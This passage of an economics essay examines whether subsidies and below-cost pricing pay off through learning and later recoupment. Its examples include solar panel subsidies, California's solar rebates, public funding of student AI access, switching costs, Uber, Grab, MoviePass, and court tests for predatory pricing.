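Irwin and Klenow had no data on firms' costs, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares using a model of competition. Adding a time trend hardly changed the average estimated learning rate, but it cut the estimate for one generation of chips from 18 per cent to 1 per cent. For that chip, at least, the data can't separate learning from the general progress of technology.

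### Who paid for cheap solar panels

Solar power is the largest test of whether subsidising early sales can make a product cheap. Germany and Japan guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity. The United States gave a tax credit worth 30 per cent of a system's cost, and California added rebates funded by a surcharge on electricity bills. China's government subsidised manufacturers. Between 2010 and 2015, the average world price of panels fell by 75 per cent.

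Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, built a model of competition among panel makers to estimate what would have happened without the subsidies to buyers. If panel makers' costs had fallen just as fast without the subsidies, people would have installed 51 per cent less solar capacity over those years. But makers would also have had less reason to invest in better panels, and including that effect raises the estimated reduction to 78 per cent.

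Much of the benefit went to people who hadn't paid for it. German subsidies prompted innovation that led to extra installations, and Gerarden estimates that 86 per cent of these were outside Germany. From 2010 to 2029, the subsidies were worth about $69 billion to buyers and $3.3 billion to panel makers, before subtracting what the subsidies cost. Reduced carbon emissions were worth another $24 billion.

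These larger figures rely on the bold assumption that all other cost savings responded to subsidies as strongly as panel efficiency did. Gerarden could observe how efficiently each firm's panels turned sunlight into electricity, but efficiency explains only 3 to 32 per cent of the fall in production costs. If only efficiency responded to subsidies, allowing for innovation raises the subsidies' total benefit by 4 per cent, instead of more than doubling it. The finding that benefits crossed borders is more secure than the estimate of their size, since the same manufacturers sell panels all over the world.

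Within a country, the households that claim the subsidy benefit first, and they tend to be wealthier. Menzilcioğlu (2025), in *Equity in Transition*, argues that solar subsidies look less regressive when we count cleaner air and the lower prices that later buyers pay because installers have gained experience.

### Putting a number on the spillover

*Evaluating the case for supporting renewable electricity* (2018) works out the largest subsidy that learning could justify for solar panels. It assumes that competition stops manufacturers from keeping the benefit of what they learn, so the whole saving on later panels is a spillover.

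Suppose the stock of panels grows by 25 per cent a year and the cost of a panel falls by 22 per cent with each doubling. Costs then fall by about 9 per cent a year. One extra panel today makes every later panel very slightly cheaper, and in the first year these savings add up to about 9 per cent of the cost of a panel. The yearly saving then shrinks as panels become cheaper. If growth and learning continued forever, the present value would be:

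**spillover as a share of cost = yearly fall in cost ÷ (yearly fall in cost + discount rate)**

With a discount rate of 3 per cent, this is 9 ÷ 12, or 75 per cent. A quarter of the cost will remain however much experience firms gain, which reduces the share to 56 per cent. Growth also slows after about 13 years, when the best sites are full, which reduces the share further to 45 per cent. Under other assumptions, the justified subsidy for solar in 2015 ranged from 34 to 51 per cent of cost. For wind power, where costs fall more slowly with experience, it was 9 to 21 per cent.

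These are ceilings. The paper suggests that governments hold auctions to find the smallest subsidy that investors will accept.

The calculation also depends on experience having caused the fall in cost. If half of the fall would have happened anyway, the justified subsidy is half as large. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules*, credit much of the fall in panel prices to research and to the scale of production. That weakens the case for subsidising installation to gain experience, since a government could fund research directly. But the subsidies may still have lowered prices by creating a market that led manufacturers to do the research and build the large factories, which is the effect that Gerarden tried to measure.

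### California's test of local learning

California's panels came from a world market, so the state had little influence on their price. But its installers could learn cheaper ways to design systems, organise crews and find customers. In *Learning-by-Doing and the Optimal Solar Policy in California*, van Benthem, Gillingham and Sweeney (2007) asked what subsidy this local learning would justify.

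They assumed that costs fall by 10 per cent with each doubling of installations and that installers can't keep the benefit to themselves. Under those assumptions, the best subsidy starts at $3.23 a watt in 2006 and falls to $0.78 by 2016. California's actual plan was very similar, starting at $3.10 and falling to $1.35. For existing homes, the plan would cost $0.6 billion in subsidies, bring consumers $1.7 billion through cheaper systems and provide $0.2 billion in environmental benefits. The environmental benefits alone are too small to justify the programme. If costs fall by much less than 5 per cent with each doubling, the best subsidy is close to zero.

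The case for the policy therefore rested on a learning rate that van Benthem and colleagues had assumed. Bollinger and Gillingham (2023) later tried to measure it in *Learning-by-Doing in Solar Photovoltaic Installations*, using data on every solar installation in California from 2002 to 2012. They found that learning reduced non-hardware costs by only about 12 cents a watt, and that little of this learning spilled over to other firms.

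California's main rebate began at $2.50 a watt. Even if the whole saving of 12 cents a watt were a spillover, installers would have to fit about 21 watts at the lower cost for every watt subsidised at that rate before the saving alone justified the rebate. Bollinger and Gillingham conclude that the incentives are hard to justify on efficiency grounds alone, although they estimate that consumers' gains and the environmental benefits together exceeded the programme's cost.

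By contrast, *Unconventional Industrial Policy in the US Residential Solar Industry* attributes the vast majority of installers' cost reductions to what they learned from rivals, under several models of how knowledge spreads. Yet it estimates that California's subsidies increased the number of installers by only 9 per cent and installations by 4 per cent. With so few extra installations, the subsidies would have added little learning, however widely it spread.

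I find Bollinger and Gillingham's result more worrying for supporters of the policy, because it undercuts the assumption that made California's plan look nearly ideal. But the estimates are so far apart that the size of the spillover among installers is still unsettled.

### Public money for access to AI

Some public bodies now pay for people's access to AI. In 2025, Estonia began giving upper-secondary students access to AI tools through a programme called AI Leap, and California State University, a public university system, bought access to ChatGPT for its students and staff.

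Suppose a government pays 100 a year for each of 10,000 students to have access to AI, and the access is worth 70 a year to the average student. The programme costs 1 million and gives students 700,000 of value. To break even, it must produce spillover benefits to other people of at least 300,000, or 30 per student, plus the cost of raising the taxes. If some students would have bought access anyway, part of the subsidy just saves them money.

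One possible spillover is knowledge of which uses of AI help students learn and which let them avoid learning. Once teachers find this out, other schools can copy what works without repeating the failures. But the ten-thousandth student probably adds much less to this knowledge than the hundredth. If the government's aim is to gain this knowledge, a trial with 1,000 students and published results would cost a tenth as much as subsidising 10,000, and might teach other schools nearly as much.

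The AI company may also learn from the students' requests. The solar calculation doesn't apply to this learning, because it assumes that manufacturers can't keep their lessons from rivals, whereas an AI company can keep its usage records private. Lessons that don't spill over to rivals give the company a reason to offer a discount itself, so a government that pays full price may be covering some of the cost that the company would have covered.

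To measure the spillover, a government would have to find out whether schools outside the programme changed what they did because of it, and whether their students did better. Counting active accounts wouldn't measure this, and comparing the exam results of students with and without access would measure only the benefit to the students who had it. The government could send detailed results to some outside schools, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest, much as Dupas compared Kenyan households whose neighbours had received different discounts. It would need to plan this before the programme starts, because there is no comparison group left once every school has heard the results.

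## How early losses are recovered from later customers

A firm that sells below cost with its own money has to earn the loss back through later profits, which is called recoupment, whereas a government that subsidises solar panels can leave the cost with taxpayers. The firm's later profits may come from the people who got the low price or from people who didn't.

### Paying 70, then 130

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs 100 a year to supply. A customer who has used one seller's product would lose 30 in time and trouble by moving to the other. The market lasts two years, and nobody discounts future money.

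As Farrell and Klemperer showed, competition lowers the first price by the amount of the switching cost. If that cost is 30, the first price falls from 100 to 70, and the winner then charges the same customer 130. The higher second price recovers the discount, so she pays 200 in all, the same as without the switching cost.

Even a customer who never thinks about the second year still pays 200 in total, because the sellers anticipate that year's sales and lower the first price to 70.

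When buyers differ in how much they want the product, the low early price and the high later price also distort what they buy, as with a cheap printer and its expensive ink. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms generally sell too much in the first period and too little in the second.

The model also exaggerates the later price. In the final year, neither seller has a reason to bid for the other's customers, because there is no later year in which to profit from them. In a market that continues, rivals keep offering discounts to new customers, and a tied-in customer can take one if her current seller charges too much. Farrell and Klemperer work out the prices for a market that new firms can enter freely and that each customer has some chance of leaving each year. Without discounting, they are:

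**new customer's price = cost − chance of staying × switching cost**

**established customer's price = new customer's price + switching cost**

If the chance of staying each year is 80 per cent, a new customer pays 76, which is 24 below cost, and an established one pays 106, which is 6 above it. Customers stay for four more years on average, so the seller recovers its loss. But a customer who leaves the market after one year keeps the whole discount, while one who stays for ten more years pays back 60. Long-staying customers therefore pay for the discounts of those who leave early, even though sellers make no profit overall.

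### When newcomers pay for someone else's discount

Many sellers can't tell old customers from new ones, or can't charge them different prices, so new customers can end up paying for part of the discount given to earlier ones. Suppose each unit costs 100 to supply, and a seller signs up 100 customers in its first year at 70, losing 3,000. In the second year, 50 newcomers arrive, and the seller charges all 150 customers 120, earning 20 on each and recovering the 3,000. The original customers have each paid 190 for two units that cost 200 to supply. Together, the newcomers have paid 1,000 more than their units cost, which covers the remaining discount to the original customers.

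The newcomers aren't tied in, but a rival with 100 tied-in customers of its own has a reason not to offer them less than 120, because it would have to give its existing customers the same price cut. Going from 120 to 110 would cost it 1,000 in revenue from those customers. A seller with few tied-in customers has less to lose, so it charges less and grows, and market shares tend to even out over time. Farrell and Klemperer think that, on balance, switching costs raise prices and profits when old and new customers pay the same price. Klemperer (1987), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, showed that later competition may be as weak as if the sellers had agreed to fix prices, and that the prospect of the resulting profits makes them compete hard for market share early on.

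A new firm has no tied-in customers, so it can offer new customers a low price without losing revenue from existing ones. New customers therefore pay for other people's discounts mainly in markets that are hard for firms to enter.

### Network effects

A product, such as a messaging service, has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Early users of such a product are valuable to the seller even if they never buy again, because they make it more attractive to later buyers.

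Suppose two incompatible products cost 100 each to supply. One person buys this year and another buys next year, and each buys only once. The second buyer would gain an extra 30 from owning the same product as the first, because the two buyers could exchange files. Whichever seller wins the first buyer can therefore charge the second 130 while its rival charges 100. Competition for that later profit pushes the first buyer's price down to 70.

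The prices are the same as in the switching-cost example, but now one person pays 70 and another pays 130. Farrell and Klemperer accept that such competition can be efficient, but note that it raises a question of fairness when the later buyers are not the ones the sellers first competed for.

The second buyer pays 30 extra for a product that the first buyer's purchase made more useful to her. If the two products had been compatible, she would have had that benefit whichever one she chose, and competition would have kept her price at 100. The first buyer would also have paid 100. In this example, incompatibility moves 30 from the late buyer to the early one without creating any value.

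In *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, Katz and Shapiro (1986) modelled competition between technologies that may have a sponsor, an owner willing to take early losses in the hope of profiting once its technology dominates. A technology without an owner has nobody to pay for an early discount. Suppose an unsponsored technology is worth 20 more to the first buyer than a sponsored one, but sells at its cost of 100. He will still prefer the sponsored one at 70, because he saves 30. Sponsorship can therefore determine which technology everyone ends up using, even if the sponsored one isn't better.

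### Ways to earn back a loss

Suppose a seller has lost 30 on each customer in its first year and wants to recover it in the second. A price rise is the most visible of several ways to do this.

| How the seller recovers the loss | Price in the second year | Cost in the second year | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher price | 130 | 100 | Tied-in customers, and newcomers charged the same price |
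| Price that falls more slowly than cost | 60 | 30 | Later buyers, although they pay less than the first ones did |
| Lower quality or tighter limits | 70 | 40 | Customers, who get less for the same price |
| Flat price for light and heavy users | 100 | 40 for three in four users, 160 for the fourth | Light users |
| Advertising worth 60 per customer | 70 | 100 | Advertisers, and users through their attention |
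| Lower payments to suppliers | 100 | 70 | Suppliers |
| No recovery | 100 | 100 | Investors |

A seller recovers its early losses as production gets cheaper if its price falls more slowly than its costs, as in the eight-unit example, where the price stayed constant. Lowering quality can produce the same profit, but it leaves customers with a worse product. A company that closes its telephone helpline may report the same drop in cost as one that finds a cheaper way to answer calls. Farrell and Klemperer point out that sellers can exploit tied-in customers through quality as well as price. A contract that fixes the later price therefore protects customers only partly, because it is hard to specify in advance exactly how good a service must be.

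At a flat price of 100, the seller earns 30 on the average user in the table, who costs 70 to serve. Each light user pays 60 more than they cost, and most of that surplus remains as profit after covering the losses on heavy users. But if a rival offers a limited plan at 50, the light users will leave, and the seller will be left with heavy users who each pay 100 and cost 160.

Money from advertisers may also come from customers in the end, since advertisers can include what they spend on ads in their own prices.

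### How recovery fails

To recover an early loss, a seller must be able to charge more than its later cost for long enough. If the switching cost drops from 30 to 10 after the seller has sold at 70, the seller can charge only 110 the next year and loses 20 on each customer over the two years.

Governments sometimes lower switching costs on purpose, for example by requiring telephone companies to let departing customers keep their numbers. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) cites two studies that found telephone prices fell after such a change. Customers who received discounts when companies were competing for their business would then keep them, and the companies' investors would lose.

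A seller can also misjudge how attached its customers are, because switching costs are hard to observe. Farrell and Klemperer report an estimate that switching banks costs Norwegian customers 4.12 per cent of their loan. In another study, the estimated cost of changing breakfast cereals was $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Farrell and Klemperer warn that the methods behind these figures assume that customers ignore the future when choosing a supplier.

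New firms are a further threat, especially if they have lower costs. An entrant that can supply the product for 60 can charge 99 and win customers who now pay 130, even though switching costs them 30. The established seller could match the offer by cutting its price below 130, but it would then recover less than planned. Farrell and Klemperer find that switching costs make it easy to enter a market on a small scale by selling to customers new to the market, but hard to enter on a large scale by winning over other firms' customers.

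Customers who expect a price rise may not take a low introductory offer. In *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, Klemperer (1987) considered buyers who understand that the seller with the most customers will charge the most later. These buyers respond less to a low first price, so sellers have less reason to offer one. If customers believe that a price cut will last, they respond strongly to it, and Farrell and Klemperer then expect switching costs to lower prices. A seller could reassure suspicious customers by guaranteeing its future price, but if it promises 100 for the second year, it can't afford to charge 70 in the first.

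### When switching costs lower prices

A seller whose customers are slow to leave has a reason to raise its price. It also has a reason to cut its price, because any customer it wins from a rival will be slow to leave too. Farrell and Klemperer expected the incentive to raise prices to be stronger in most cases. Dubé and colleagues found that the incentive to cut them can be stronger when products differ and customers sometimes switch anyway.

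In one simple model, two sellers compete for a customer whose preferences vary from one period to the next. As the switching cost increased from zero, the average price first fell and then rose. At one level of switching cost, the customer had a 77 per cent chance of staying loyal, yet the average price was still lower than with no switching cost. When the sellers ignored future profits, switching costs always raised the price. The low prices therefore came from sellers competing for customers who would be valuable later.

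To see which case is realistic, Dubé and colleagues used American households' purchase records for orange juice and margarine. They estimated that switching brands cost a typical household the equivalent of 15 to 60 per cent of the product's price. When they put these figures into a more detailed model, prices were lower than without switching costs. In the 2009 version of *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, prices were as much as 18 per cent lower, and they didn't rise even when the switching cost was about as large as the price.

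These prices come from simulations, and the switching cost for orange juice is mostly habit. A company moving ten years of records to new software may face a cost far outside this range. Dubé and colleagues also found that switching costs raise prices when the competing products are identical. Still, their results weaken the common assumption that a firm with loyal customers can easily recover its early losses, because rivals may keep prices low indefinitely to attract those customers.

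### Ride-hailing

Ride-hailing companies spent heavily on cheap fares and payments to drivers in the 2010s. In 2016, Uber made an adjusted loss of $2.8 billion outside China on $20 billion of bookings, according to Fortune's *Here's How Much Uber Made in Revenue in 2016* (2017). That is 14 cents for every dollar customers spent. The loss also includes costs such as engineering and expansion into new cities, so it doesn't show that Uber lost money on the average ride.

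Uber made its first full-year profit as a public company in 2023 (Fortune, 2024). The table shows its annual results, from EDGAR Lookup's *Uber Technologies, Inc*, and its accumulated deficit (total past losses minus past profits), from edgar.tools' *Uber Technologies, Inc*.

| Year | Net profit or loss, $ billion | Accumulated deficit at year end, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −0.5 | 23.6 |
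| 2022 | −9.1 | 32.8 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 30.6 |
| 2024 | 9.9 | 20.7 |
| 2025 | 10.1 | 10.6 |

Uber recovered about a third of its losses in three years, excluding one-off tax gains of $6.4 billion in 2024 and $5.0 billion in 2025. Including those gains raises the share to two thirds, which overstates the recovery. The losses are also an imprecise measure of subsidies, because most of the 2022 loss came from a fall in the value of Uber's stakes in other companies, and the accounts also cover food delivery.

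Even a deficit of zero would only return the dollars lost, with nothing for the wait. An investor who wanted 10 per cent a year would need $2.36 in 2025 for each dollar lost in 2016. (Some early investors did well anyway by selling their shares to people who expected later profits.)

Uber and Lyft fares have risen a great deal, but it is hard to say how much of the rise recovers early losses. The cost of a US ride rose by 92 per cent between January 2018 and July 2021, according to Rakuten Intelligence data reported in CNBC Africa's *Why Uber And Lyft Rides Got So Expensive* (2021). At the end of that period, the companies had about 40 per cent fewer drivers than they needed. Popular Science's *Why your Uber and Lyft rides keep getting more expensive* adds that most of the increase came in the last year and a half, when the pandemic had disrupted the supply of drivers. A shortage would have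 raised fares even if the companies had never offered discounts.

The average American ride-hailing fare rose by 9.6 per cent in 2025, from $21.58 to $23.66, according to data from the research firm Gridwise in Entrepreneur's *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year*. In a January 2026 survey of 1,000 ride-hailing and delivery customers, 60.4 per cent said they had cut back because of higher prices. People often overstate how much they will cut back, but the answers suggest that many customers aren't firmly locked in.

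Uber may have recovered some of its early losses from drivers. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. Uber used to keep a fixed 25 per cent of each fare. In 2023, it began to set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Its average share stayed at 25 per cent, but its median share rose to 29 per cent. It kept more than half of some fares, and on some other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger paid.

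Uber took its largest percentage shares from the most expensive trips, so the amount it kept could rise even though its average percentage didn't. For each hour a driver spent on trips, the amount it kept rose 38 per cent, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Drivers' hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for work, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 after inflation in the year after the change.

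This is consistent with Uber recovering earlier losses from both passengers and drivers, but the study can't show that the new pricing was the cause. The first period includes the pandemic, and more drivers were competing for work in the second. The drivers had also volunteered their data through a group that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most drivers.

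The effect of ending competition is clearer in Singapore. In March 2018, Uber sold its Southeast Asian business to its closest rival, Grab, in exchange for a 27.5 per cent stake in Grab. The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore found in *Grab-Uber Merger* (2018) that effective fares, which are what passengers pay after discounts, then rose by 10 to 15 per cent. Grab told The Edge Singapore that it had not raised fares since the deal.

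Both statements could be true. If a ride has a standard fare of 12 and a discount of 2, halving the discount raises what the passenger pays from 10 to 11, or 10 per cent, without changing the standard fare. The regulator had received complaints about fewer promotions and smaller payments to drivers. Grab had also made its reward points harder to earn and worth less, and none of these changes would have shown up in a study of standard fares alone.

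Grab could do this because it had about 80 per cent of the market and was hard to challenge. Passengers want a service with many drivers, and drivers want one with many passengers, so a small rival struggles to attract either. Grab had also signed exclusive agreements with taxi companies, car rental firms and some drivers. CCCS fined Grab and Uber, banned the exclusive agreements and told Grab to keep its earlier pricing formula and commission rates, but left it free to decide how many discounts to offer. Uber appealed and lost in December 2020, according to CCCS (2021).

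### MoviePass

MoviePass, an American cinema subscription service, had few of the advantages that helped Grab. In August 2017, it cut its price to $9.95 a month for up to one film a day. It generally paid cinemas the full price of each ticket, about $9 on average. MoviePass therefore made about $1 a month on a subscriber who saw one film and lost about $17 on one who saw three. It needed about 18 subscribers who saw one film to cover the loss on each subscriber who saw three.

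The offer appealed most to people who went to the cinema often. MoviePass had more than 3 million subscribers by the middle of 2018, but growth increased its losses because each extra ticket cost as much as the last. The company hoped to earn money from advertising, data about its subscribers and a share of cinemas' revenue, but none of these came close to covering the cost of the tickets.

MoviePass also could not simply raise its price later, because subscribers had little to lose by leaving and could see the same films at the same cinemas without it. In June 2018, the cinema chain AMC launched its own subscription at $19.95 a month for up to three films a week. AMC could fill seats that would otherwise have been empty, while MoviePass had to buy every ticket.

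MoviePass then limited its customers to three films a month in August 2018. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that the company had also invalidated the passwords of some frequent users to stop them from seeing films. The service closed in September 2019, and its parent company, Helios and Matheson Analytics, filed for bankruptcy in January 2020, leaving investors and creditors with the losses from the cheap tickets.

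## Telling an investment price from predatory pricing

Grab gained its power over fares in Singapore by buying out its closest rival. A firm can also try to get rid of a rival by charging so little that the rival gives up. This is predatory pricing if the low price is profitable only because it drives out or weakens rivals. Predatory pricing is hard to detect because a firm investing in experience or a customer base may charge the same price.

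### One price, two motives

Suppose a product costs 10 a unit to make. At a price of 12, a firm would sell 100 units this year and earn 200. At 8, it would sell 200 units and lose 400, so choosing the lower price costs it 600.

If the extra experience cuts later costs by 700 in total, the lower price is profitable even if the firm's rival stays in the market. Now suppose the experience saves only 400, but the lower price also raises the rival's chance of leaving from 10 to 40 per cent, and the rival's exit would be worth 1,000 to the firm. The higher chance of exit is worth 300 on average, so the lower price again has an expected benefit of 700. But in this case the firm would not choose the lower price if the rival's chance of leaving stayed at 10 per cent.

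*The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare* (Cabral and Riordan, 1997) defines an action as predatory if a different action would make rivals more likely to survive, and would also earn the firm more if it had no effect on their survival. By this definition, only the second firm's price is predatory, although both firms charge 8 and lose 2 on each unit. The second firm's price is still partly an investment, since experience recovers 400 of the 600 it loses.

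A price above cost can also be predatory. If the product cost 7 to make, cutting the price from 12 to 8 would lower this year's profit from 500 to 200. Later savings of 200 would not make up for the lost 300, so the cut would be profitable only with the gain of 300 from the rival's possible exit. Selling below cost is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for predation.

Cabral and Riordan also show that a ban on predation can help or harm buyers. If the low price hardly changes the rival's chance of leaving, a ban takes away a discount and protects little competition. A ban helps if the rival would probably have survived without the predation, and if the rival responds to predation by cutting its own output so much that the market price barely falls. A court would find these conditions hard to verify. A rival might also abuse the ban by cutting its output on purpose to make the other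 firm's behaviour count as predatory, and then suing for damages.

### Separating the motives

Learning by doing can produce this kind of conflict even if no firm plans to monopolise the market. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, Cabral and Riordan (1994) modelled two firms with learning curves competing for a series of buyers. Under some conditions, the leading firm is more likely to win the next sale, and its advantage grows with its lead. Learning then leaves the firms worse off, probably because they compete so hard to get ahead, although society gains from it. If firms can also save fixed costs by leaving the market, the leader's low price may push the other firm out.

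Besanko and colleagues built on this model. They call the two parts of a sale's future value the advantage-building motive, which is the gain from improving the firm's own position, and the advantage-denying motive, which is the gain from keeping the sale and its experience from the rival. The pricing rule becomes:

**marginal revenue = marginal cost − advantage-building motive − (chance that the rival would otherwise win the sale × advantage-denying motive)**

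Suppose a firm expects later profits of 58 if it wins the next sale, 50 if nobody does and 44 if its rival does. The advantage-building motive is 58 − 50 = 8, and the advantage-denying motive is 50 − 44 = 6. If the firm loses the sale, the rival has an even chance of winning it; otherwise the buyer buys nothing. The future value of the sale is therefore 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 11. If the firm's marginal cost is 10, it sets its price as if that cost were 10 − 11 = −1.

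Part of each motive comes from the sale's effect on the rival's chance of leaving the market. Suppose that chance is 10 per cent, rising to 15 per cent if the firm wins the sale and falling to 5 per cent if the rival does. If the rival's exit is worth 20 to the firm, each change of 5 percentage points is worth 1. Exit then contributes 1 to the advantage-building motive and 0.5 to the other, which is halved to allow for the even chance.

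Besanko and colleagues consider three places to draw the line between predation and legitimate competition. The table applies them to this example.

| Gains that count as predatory | Amount | Cost the firm could still use to set its price |
|---|---|---|
| All future gains from the sale | 11 | 10 |
| Gains from holding the rival back | 3 | 2 |
| Gains from the rival's possible exit | 1.5 | 0.5 |

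*Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2020) turns such definitions into tests. A firm fails a test if it would have earned more at a higher price, leaving out the gains that count as predatory. The firm in the example would fail all three versions, but it would need only a small price rise to pass the narrowest. A regulator would first have to estimate the firm's motives, because they depend on what the firm expects and don't appear in its accounts.

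A definition of predation based only on a rival's exit may miss much of the harm. Sweeting (2012), in *Discussion of Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov's The Economics of Predation*, pointed out that the biggest incentives in that paper's model come from staying ahead of the rival. A firm may therefore profit from keeping a competitor weak for years without driving it out.

### Why aggressive and mild competition can coexist

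In Besanko and colleagues' main numerical example, the first unit costs 10 to make, and costs fall by a quarter with each doubling of output up to the fifteenth unit. The same costs and demand can lead to very different outcomes.

| | Aggressive outcome | Mild outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price of both firms | −34.78 | 5.05 |
| Leader's price after one sale | 0.08 | 5.34 |
| Follower's price at that point | 3.63 | 6.29 |
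| Follower's chance of leaving each period | 22% | 0% |
| Average price in the long run | 8.26 | 5.24 |
| Consumers' total gain, present value | 104.18 | 109.07 |

In the aggressive outcome, the leader charges 0.08 for a unit that costs 7.50 to make. The follower has most likely left by the fourth period, and the leader then raises its price to 8.62. In the mild outcome, both firms survive and end up with the same costs.

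The firms' expectations determine which outcome occurs, and these expectations are self-fulfilling. A firm that leaves can sell its assets for between 0 and 3. If the follower expects the leader to keep its price near zero, staying is worth so little that the follower will leave if it gets a good offer for its assets. The leader has a reason to keep its price that low only because the follower might leave. If both firms expect to share the market, staying is worth more to the follower than selling its assets, and the leader has nothing to gain from a price war.

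Aggressive outcomes are more common when costs fall steeply with experience, when the two products are similar and when firms that leave the market can sell their assets for more. Besanko and colleagues suggest that regulators could discourage these outcomes by publishing guidelines and pursuing prominent cases, so that firms stop expecting predation to work.

Comparing price with cost at launch would not distinguish the two outcomes. Even in the mild one, both firms start by selling for about half of what a unit costs to make, though neither has any prospect of driving the other out.

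### What happens if firms ignore predatory gains

To measure the effect of predatory incentives, Besanko and colleagues imagined a regulator who could force firms to ignore them when setting prices. They recalculated the outcomes for many combinations of learning rate and product differentiation. The table shows the averages. Concentration is 0.5 if two firms share the market equally and 1 under a monopoly.

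| What firms must ignore | Long-run concentration | Long-run price | Consumers' long-run gain per period | Consumers' total gain, present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 6.71 | 4.57 | 123.59 |
| All future gains | 0.56 | 5.92 | 5.41 | 70.03 |
| Gains from holding the rival back | 0.56 | 5.89 | 5.46 | 121.31 |
| Gains from the rival's possible exit | 0.61 | 6.43 | 4.88 | 122.14 |

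In the model, making firms ignore all future gains cuts the long-run price by 12 per cent, but it lowers consumers' total gain by 43 per cent. Early buyers bear this loss, because firms no longer compete for them with low prices. Under other pairs of assumptions, consumers' total gain falls by 40 and 47 per cent. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the model's totals include gains from launch prices far below zero.

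Making firms ignore only the gains from holding a rival back lowers the long-run price just as much, and reduces consumers' total gain by less than 2 per cent. In a 2012 working version of the study, Besanko and colleagues wrote that such restrictions come closest to benefiting consumers in both the short and the long run. These results make a good case against treating every sacrifice of current profit as predatory. They give weaker support to any particular rule, because the effects vary widely with the assumptions. For example, the narrowest restriction tends to improve outcomes when costs fall by 25 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, but to worsen them when costs fall by 30 per cent.

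### Buyers who want to keep two suppliers

The buyers in this model purchase once and ignore how their choice affects later competition. A large company that buys every year might pay slightly more to keep a second supplier in business.

*Dynamic Price Competition, Learning-by-Doing, and Strategic Buyers* (Sweeting, Jia and colleagues, 2022) adds such buyers to the same model. In the main example, the aggressive outcome disappears once each buyer expects to receive 15 per cent of buyers' future gains, as it would with about seven equal buyers. This modest foresight is enough because a single sale can persuade the follower to stay in the market for good. Buyers don't necessarily benefit, because firms may also compete less on price at launch when nobody fears monopoly.

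Predation therefore seems less plausible where a few large customers buy repeatedly than where millions of people each buy a little. But large buyers do not always protect against it. *Dynamic Seller Competition When Buyers Have Bargaining Power* (Deng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) models buyers who negotiate prices and finds that moderate bargaining power often strengthens the leader's incentives relative to the follower's, because the leader expects its lead to last longer.

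### Cost and recoupment in court

Courts can't observe a firm's motives, so they rely heavily on cost. In 1975 the lawyers Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed that a price below marginal cost should count as predatory, with average variable cost as a practical substitute. Many US courts adopted some version of this rule. Under this rule on its own, the mild launch in the model would count as predatory, and so would Lockheed's long period of selling the TriStar at a loss, which never led to a monopoly. Besanko and colleagues conclude that such a rule is probably too strict where firms learn from production.

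In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that a claimant alleging predatory pricing must show that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the firm was sufficiently likely to earn back its losses. That likelihood must be a "dangerous probability" under the main monopoly law and a "reasonable prospect" under the law on price discrimination. The Court reasoned that if the firm doesn't earn back its losses, consumers simply benefit from the low price. It did not decide which measure of cost to use.

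The Court's scepticism owed much to economists at the University of Chicago. In 1958, John McGee argued that a predator with most of the market would lose more than its victims, who could close temporarily and return when prices rose. He also argued that the predator could buy its rivals instead of undercutting them.

Later economists showed that predation can work when rivals or their lenders don't know the predator's costs. Wansley and Weinstein (2023), in *Venture Predation*, describe several versions that Patrick Bolton, Joseph Brodley and Michael Riordan set out in 2000. In one, an established firm cuts its price wherever a newcomer is testing a product, so the newcomer can't learn what normal demand is. In another, the low price makes a rival look badly run, and its investors withdraw. In Sacramento in the 1980s, for example, a cable television company cut its prices drastically in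 response to a new competitor, which left after its backers stopped funding it.

These theories have had little effect on US courts. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan found that no claimant won a predatory pricing case in federal court in the six years after *Brooke Group*.

European law is easier on claimants when the firm is dominant. In *AKZO* (1991), the European Court of Justice held that a dominant firm abuses its position if it prices below average variable cost. A price between average variable cost and average total cost is also an abuse if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the firm could recoup its losses.

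Suppose a dominant firm has an average variable cost of 4 and an average total cost of 8. If it charges 3, it breaks the European rule, but a US claimant would still have to show likely recoupment. At 6, the European case depends on evidence of a plan to drive out a rival, while a US court that uses average variable cost would dismiss the claim. At 9, the firm passes both cost tests even if driving out a rival is its aim.

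Proof of recoupment doesn't show why a firm priced below cost, because a firm that invests in learning also expects to earn back its losses. In the example at the start of this section, both firms recover 700. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan would therefore let a firm defend a below-cost price by showing that it expands the market or lowers costs through learning, and that these gains would recover the loss even if no rivals were excluded. This defence would clear the first firm but not the second. But it depends on forecasts of cost savings, and usually only the accused firm has the data to make them.

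### Investors who sell before recoupment

Investors may profit from below-cost pricing even if the company never recovers its losses. In what Wansley and Weinstein call venture predation, venture capitalists fund a start-up's losses while it undercuts its rivals. The investors and founders then sell their shares to people who still expect the company to become a monopoly and earn high profits.

Suppose investors spend 100 on below-cost pricing for a company. The company then has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a monopoly worth 2,000, and is otherwise worthless. Later investors would pay up to 200 for it, so the early ones can double their money before anyone knows whether the company will become a monopoly. A court might find that a 10 per cent chance of recoupment is too small to make the pricing illegal.

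Wansley and Weinstein apply the theory to Uber, the office-rental company WeWork and the scooter-rental company Bird. Bird began renting out scooters in 2017 and at one point charged $1 plus 10 to 15 cents a minute. It placed large numbers of them on pavements, where many were damaged or stolen. The company lost $212 million in 2018, and its founder sold $44 million of shares in June of that year. Bird later raised its charge to 39 cents a minute, but its value fell after it went public in 2021.

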